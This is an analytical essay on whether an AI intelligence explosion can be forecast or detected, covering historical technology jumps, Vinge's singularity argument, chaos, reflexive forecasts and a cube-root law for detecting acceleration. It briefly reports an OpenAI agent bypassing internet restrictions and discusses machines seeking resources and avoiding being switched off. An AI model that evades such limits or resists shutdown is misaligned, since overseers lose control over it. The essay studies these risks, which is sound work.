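| Event | What improved | Years of progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
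| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several famous breakthroughs did not produce a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Penicillin produced no such jump in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, an image-recognition system, produced none in the error rate on its test. The best chess programs also improved without one from 1984 to 2018.

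About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain one, so it treats its counts as a loose upper limit for technology in general. On average, each trend had about one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, a forecaster who models a single trend has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a jump in a decade. But if a hundred such trends were independent, the chance that at least one would jump during the decade would be 63 per cent.

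The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the trend assumed beforehand. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from 0.5 to 2, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. That jump equals about 5,600 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential, with a doubling every 500 years, which is close to AI Impacts' estimate, but three million years if the trend was linear.

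The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that the warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, with a singularity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. The growth the hyperbola predicted did not happen. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and by many measures no one built a bigger ship for forty years.

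Measuring jumps in years also works badly for a technology that already improves quickly. If an AI system's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress means 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A sudden eightfold increase would shock forecasters but count as only one year. In the seventeen-month example, software is just over three years ahead of its old trend at month 16, 20 days before the singularity. It gets ten years ahead only in the last three or four hours. By AI Impacts' standard, almost the whole intelligence explosion would pass without a discontinuity, so the rarity of large jumps in the past is weak evidence against an explosion.

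### Jumps that people could have foreseen

Some of these jumps came when steady progress reached a threshold. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919 because no plane could fly that far without stopping. Planes were getting faster every year, but this didn't affect the record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The record then jumped because it reflected years of gains in speed at once.

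Grace argues that an observer could plausibly have predicted the missile jump too. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must first reach about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the time. Someone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have worked out that the speed record would jump as soon as a rocket could make the crossing.

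Research by AI could have a similar threshold. When AI takes over the last essential task that still needs people, its years of improvement at the other tasks could suddenly speed up research. Forecasters who tracked only the overall pace of research would not see this coming, but they might if they tracked each task separately.

Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee because they depended on a new physical effect, fission. Scientists had only recently discovered it, and by the time they understood that it made a bomb possible, building one was already worth a huge effort. The trend in earlier explosives provided no information about such a bomb.

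### Vinge's wall

All these jumps happened in a world where people made the decisions. Vinge thought that a singularity would be different. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an online copy of his essay, described science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not know. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

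1. Minds greater than ours will come to shape events.
2. We cannot predict what such minds will do.
3. We therefore cannot predict events after they arrive.

Vinge did not strictly apply his own argument that what follows greater-than-human intelligence is unpredictable. He predicted that competition would defeat any attempt to ban machines with such intelligence, and that people who tried to confine one would fail. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His argument does not imply that the date is hard to forecast, since it concerns only what happens afterwards. But he thought the event that set off the runaway might surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were only adjusting a few settings.

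In 1998 Hanson collected replies to Vinge from scientists, philosophers and writers. Some disputed the first premise. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that great intelligence does not necessarily bring the desire or ability to rule, and noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. The philosopher Max More argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected a "surge" instead of a singularity.

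More's point is a good reason to expect some delay between a superintelligence's first appearance and its full effect on the world, but the delay could be short, because companies might eagerly give such a system money and staff. Nielsen's point is weaker when there are many AI systems. Even if most of them didn't seek power, a single one that did could change the course of events.

### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

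The second premise doesn't distinguish between predicting an agent's actions and predicting their outcome. Yudkowsky has used chess to illustrate the difference. Someone who could predict every move of a much stronger player could play just as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move, but can still predict with some confidence that the stronger player will win. The Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, makes it possible to forecast scores from their ratings alone. A player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91 per cent of the available points.

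The forecast in the chess example depends on knowing that the player is trying to win, since a strong player who wanted to lose could probably do that too. Likewise, a superintelligence is predictable only to the extent that people know its aims. In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people could know them, because a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake. There might be only a few likely values, each leading the world towards a different end state. Reliably giving an AI system the values its developers intend is still an open problem, so such mistakes may turn out to be usual.

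People may be able to predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final aim. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro later argued that very different final aims make the same intermediate aims useful. A machine whose aim is to prove theorems and one whose aim is to make paper clips can both use more energy and more computers, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. This is a useful warning, but it does not show how, when or how successfully a machine would pursue these intermediate aims. It also assumes that the machine has lasting aims and plans ahead to achieve them.

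Physical limits also constrain any mind. Nielsen mentioned the speed of light and a 1982 theorem that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The theorem followed from physics known since the 1920s, which suggests that existing theories still contain undiscovered limits on future machines.

Some supposed limits turn out to be wrong, though. Physicists understood a theory from 1957 to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but by 1988 they had ceramic materials that worked at about 125. A limit that follows from the speed of light is much more reliable than one that follows from a theory of the materials known at the time. Even the most reliable limits allow an enormous range of possible futures.

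Hanson objected most strongly to Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. He thought goldfish can't understand human beings because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already understand a good deal about how different minds might work. He saw a thickening "fog of possibilities" instead of a wall, and complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping clever people from thinking further.

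A world with superintelligence seems hard to predict, but not completely unpredictable. Nielsen counted a prediction as useful if it identified some futures as more likely than others, and people can make predictions about such a world that meet this standard. But governments usually need more specific predictions. For example, the prediction that a superintelligence will probably get what it wants may be correct, but a minister could do very little with it.

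### Small errors that grow

Forecasting can fail even when no superior mind is involved. Vinge compared starting a singularity to starting an avalanche, which small things can set off, and it may not be clear which nudge would send it in a better direction. Kay Hamacher made a related idea precise with a model of prices, which Sandberg describes. Hamacher had criticized the equations Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed for leaving out competition, coordination and the allocation of resources.

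In Hamacher's model, this year's output determines the price, and producers use that price to choose next year's output. Depending on the supply and demand curves, output may settle down, repeat in a cycle or vary chaotically. In a simple chaotic case, let q be output as a share of its maximum, and let the price be 1 − q. Suppose producers make 4p(1 − p) at price p, so they produce little when the price is very low or very high. Next year's output is then 4q(1 − q).

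| Year | Output starting at 0.300 | Output starting at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

The rule has no random element, and the two starting values differ by only a thousandth of the maximum. But the gap doubles every year on average, so the forecast is useless after about ten years. Forecasting ten years further ahead would require measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely. Hamacher found that this kind of prediction horizon became more likely when he varied the model's settings to imitate new products replacing old ones.

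The model shows that ordinary markets could make a forecast useless long before any superintelligence arrived. It doesn't show that AI development is chaotic, and the equation for self-improving software is not chaotic. In the seventeen-month example, raising the starting quality by 1 per cent brings the singularity forward by only two days. The same change raises software quality at month 16 by 31 per cent, so an error in the starting value matters more when forecasting the level of technology on a given day. Averages remain predictable even under chaos. In the price example, long-run output averages half the maximum from almost any starting point, so a forecaster who can't give the output for year 30 can still give probabilities for it.

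### Processes with no shortcut

Forecasting usually relies on a shortcut for calculating an outcome before it happens. For example, a forecaster can find a technology's capability after 30 doublings by multiplying its starting level by 2³⁰, without working through each doubling. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many processes have no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility.

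His best-known example, Rule 30, updates a row of black and white cells in steps. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were white, or if the left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The rule is simple, but the pattern that grows from a single black cell looks random. No known formula gives the colour of the middle cell after a million steps with much less computation than running them all, though nobody has proved that such a formula is impossible.

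If each AI experiment depends on the results of the one before, the only way to learn what the thousandth will show may be to do the first 999. A forecaster would then need to run the research faster than the AI companies, which is hardly possible if the companies have more computers and better researchers. Perfect knowledge of the starting point wouldn't help, as it would with a chaotic system.

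However, a process can be irreducible in detail and still have simple overall behaviour. Engineers predict the pressure in a gas tank without tracking individual molecules. AI researchers can often estimate how well a large model will perform by extrapolating from small training runs, even though they can't predict the millions of adjustments made during training. So although irreducibility makes it hard to forecast which discoveries will come next, the pace of discovery might still follow a simple curve.

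### Relations that last only while people behave the same way

A curve that fits past data well can stop giving good forecasts when people change their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the models governments used to choose economic policy. Suppose unemployment has been lower in years when prices rose unexpectedly fast. A government might conclude that it can reduce unemployment by keeping inflation high. But once workers and companies expect high inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit disappears. The old data were correct, but they came from a period when people did not yet expect high inflation.

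One of the AI Futures Project's forecasting methods extends the past relation between an AI company's revenue and the ability of its systems. This method could mislead forecasters in an intelligence explosion, because the relation depends on companies selling their best systems. A company might gain more by keeping its best system for its own research, so its revenue could level off just as its AI improved fastest. A forecaster who relied on revenue would then wrongly infer that progress was slowing.

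Safety rules could have the same effect. If companies now take a month to test each new system, a government might expect a required three-month test to add two months to each release. Companies could respond by testing earlier versions during training, or by releasing fewer and larger updates. The delay might then be shorter than the government expected, and the jumps between systems might be bigger.

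Lucas wanted economists to build models on things that would stay the same when policy changed, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This is good advice for ordinary economic policy but hard to follow for a singularity, because the technology itself would change and the researchers whose behaviour produced the data would no longer be doing the research.

### Forecasts that change what happens

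People may also react to the forecast itself. A warning can lead companies or governments to slow down, which delays or prevents the predicted event. It can also bring the event closer, because a company that believes a rival will automate its research within a year may buy more chips and cut its own safety tests.

Several AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI took a two-week pause in August from training intended for deployed models and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Both decisions followed incidents or warning signs involving OpenAI's own systems, so neither was mainly a reaction to a predicted singularity.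 They are evidence that development can slow for reasons that growth equations leave out.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closer to reacting to a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and called on companies and governments to coordinate the pace of progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, but President Trump refused to slow progress, so people responded differently to the same warnings.

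A two-week pause alone has little effect on a forecast. If software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, two weeks is about a tenth of a doubling. A coordinated slowdown could change the date by years, and then the forecaster would have to predict politics as well as technology.

There may be no correct forecast to publish, because governments may react to the forecast itself. Suppose an intelligence explosion would arrive in 24 months if nobody reacted, and governments would impose a 12-month delay whenever the official forecast was shorter than 30 months. Any forecast shorter than 30 months would be wrong because the delay would push the explosion back to 36 months. Any forecast of 30 months or more would also be wrong, because nobody would act and the explosion would arrive after 24.

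The problem disappears if governments react gradually. Suppose they impose half a month of delay for each month by which the forecast falls short of 36. A forecast of 28 months then leads to a four-month delay, and the explosion arrives after 28 months, as predicted. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist in many cases like this. To find it, though, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

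Forecasters can avoid some of this by stating their conditions, as the AI Futures Project does when it gives dates for a world with no deliberate slowdown. But if a slowdown then happens, nobody can check the date, and the record could look much the same whether the warning worked or was always wrong.

### Could anyone tell that it had begun?

Detecting an intelligence explosion early would help even if nobody could forecast it. Li and colleagues studied how soon an observer could detect one in their model, in which improvements arrive at random times.

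The observer has to decide from the record whether progress is steady or accelerating. If it is steady, improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which produces ordinary exponential growth. If it is accelerating, each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by the same factor, e^ℓ. With the numbers from the seventeen-month example and improvements that double software quality, ℓ is 0.27, so each improvement makes the next ones arrive 1.31 times as fast. The observer records the waiting times until n improvements have arrived, then decides which explanation fits them better. The chance of a mistake should be no more than 5 per cent, whichever explanation is true.

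A discontinuous change is hard to forecast because the waiting times between successes vary so much. Even when the average rate of progress is constant, about one wait in ten lasts less than a tenth of the average. A single quick success is therefore weak evidence of a change, and an observer has to look for a pattern across many waits.

The evidence accumulates slowly at first and then quickly. After k improvements, the two explanations differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the arrival rate, and the next wait provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of that difference. Adding this up over n waits gives about ℓ²n³/3. The observer can decide once the total reaches 4z², where z depends on the permitted error and is 1.645 for 5 per cent. Solving for n gives the number of improvements needed:

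n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

The number of improvements needed is proportional to the cube root of 1/ℓ², which Li and colleagues call the cube-root law. If each improvement speeds up progress by an eighth as much on the logarithmic scale, the observer needs four times as many. For an error of 5 per cent, the number is about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3). This formula is only approximate unless ℓ is small, so Li and colleagues also calculated the exact numbers.

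| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Improvements needed | Average time of decision | Average time left | Share of the expected total time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

If each improvement doubles software quality, the formula gives 7.6 improvements, but the exact answer is nine, because with eight the chance of error is still 6.4 per cent. After nine improvements, software is 512 times better than at the start and progress is more than 11 times as fast. About 9 per cent of the expected time to the singularity remains, which is 1.7 months on average, with a 90 per cent chance of between 0.85 and 2.8 months.

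An observer does much better if progress consists of many small steps. If each step improves the software by 1 per cent, the observer decides when the software is only 3.6 times better than at the start, and more than nine months almost certainly remain. The observer needs to see more improvements before deciding, but they arrive every few days.

The test is very favourable to the observer. Its main assumptions are these:

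- The observer knows the original rate of progress exactly.
- The observer knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next.
- Any acceleration starts on the first day of the record.
- The observer sees every improvement and the moment it arrives.
- The observer makes a single decision after a number of improvements fixed in advance.

Real observers have none of these advantages. If the original rate is unknown, calculations by Li and colleagues suggest that about 1.59 times as many improvements are needed, though they have not proved it. In the doubling case, an observer would need about 14 improvements instead of nine and would have less than two weeks left on average. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements can guarantee a reliable answer. An observer who repeats the test after every improvement also has more chances to raise a false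 alarm, so the 5 per cent limit no longer applies.

AI companies also don't publish dated lists of their improvements. They publish papers, new models and measures of activity, such as OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that such figures don't measure effective research effort. OpenAI's computing power was also growing, so more activity doesn't necessarily mean that each improvement was speeding up the next.

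Distinguishing acceleration from steady progress is not enough to detect a singularity, because software with a fixed deployment delay can accelerate for years without ever reaching one. Its early record could look much like that of software that does reach one.

The law limits only what an observer can learn from the waiting times. An inspector inside a company could see how staff spend their time and which experiments are waiting for computers, and might recognise the change sooner. A government could also act on weaker evidence. If it accepted a 20 per cent chance of error either way, a rough calculation with the same method gives about six doublings instead of nine. That would leave nearly four months on average, which is still too short for a safeguard that takes twelve months to put in place.
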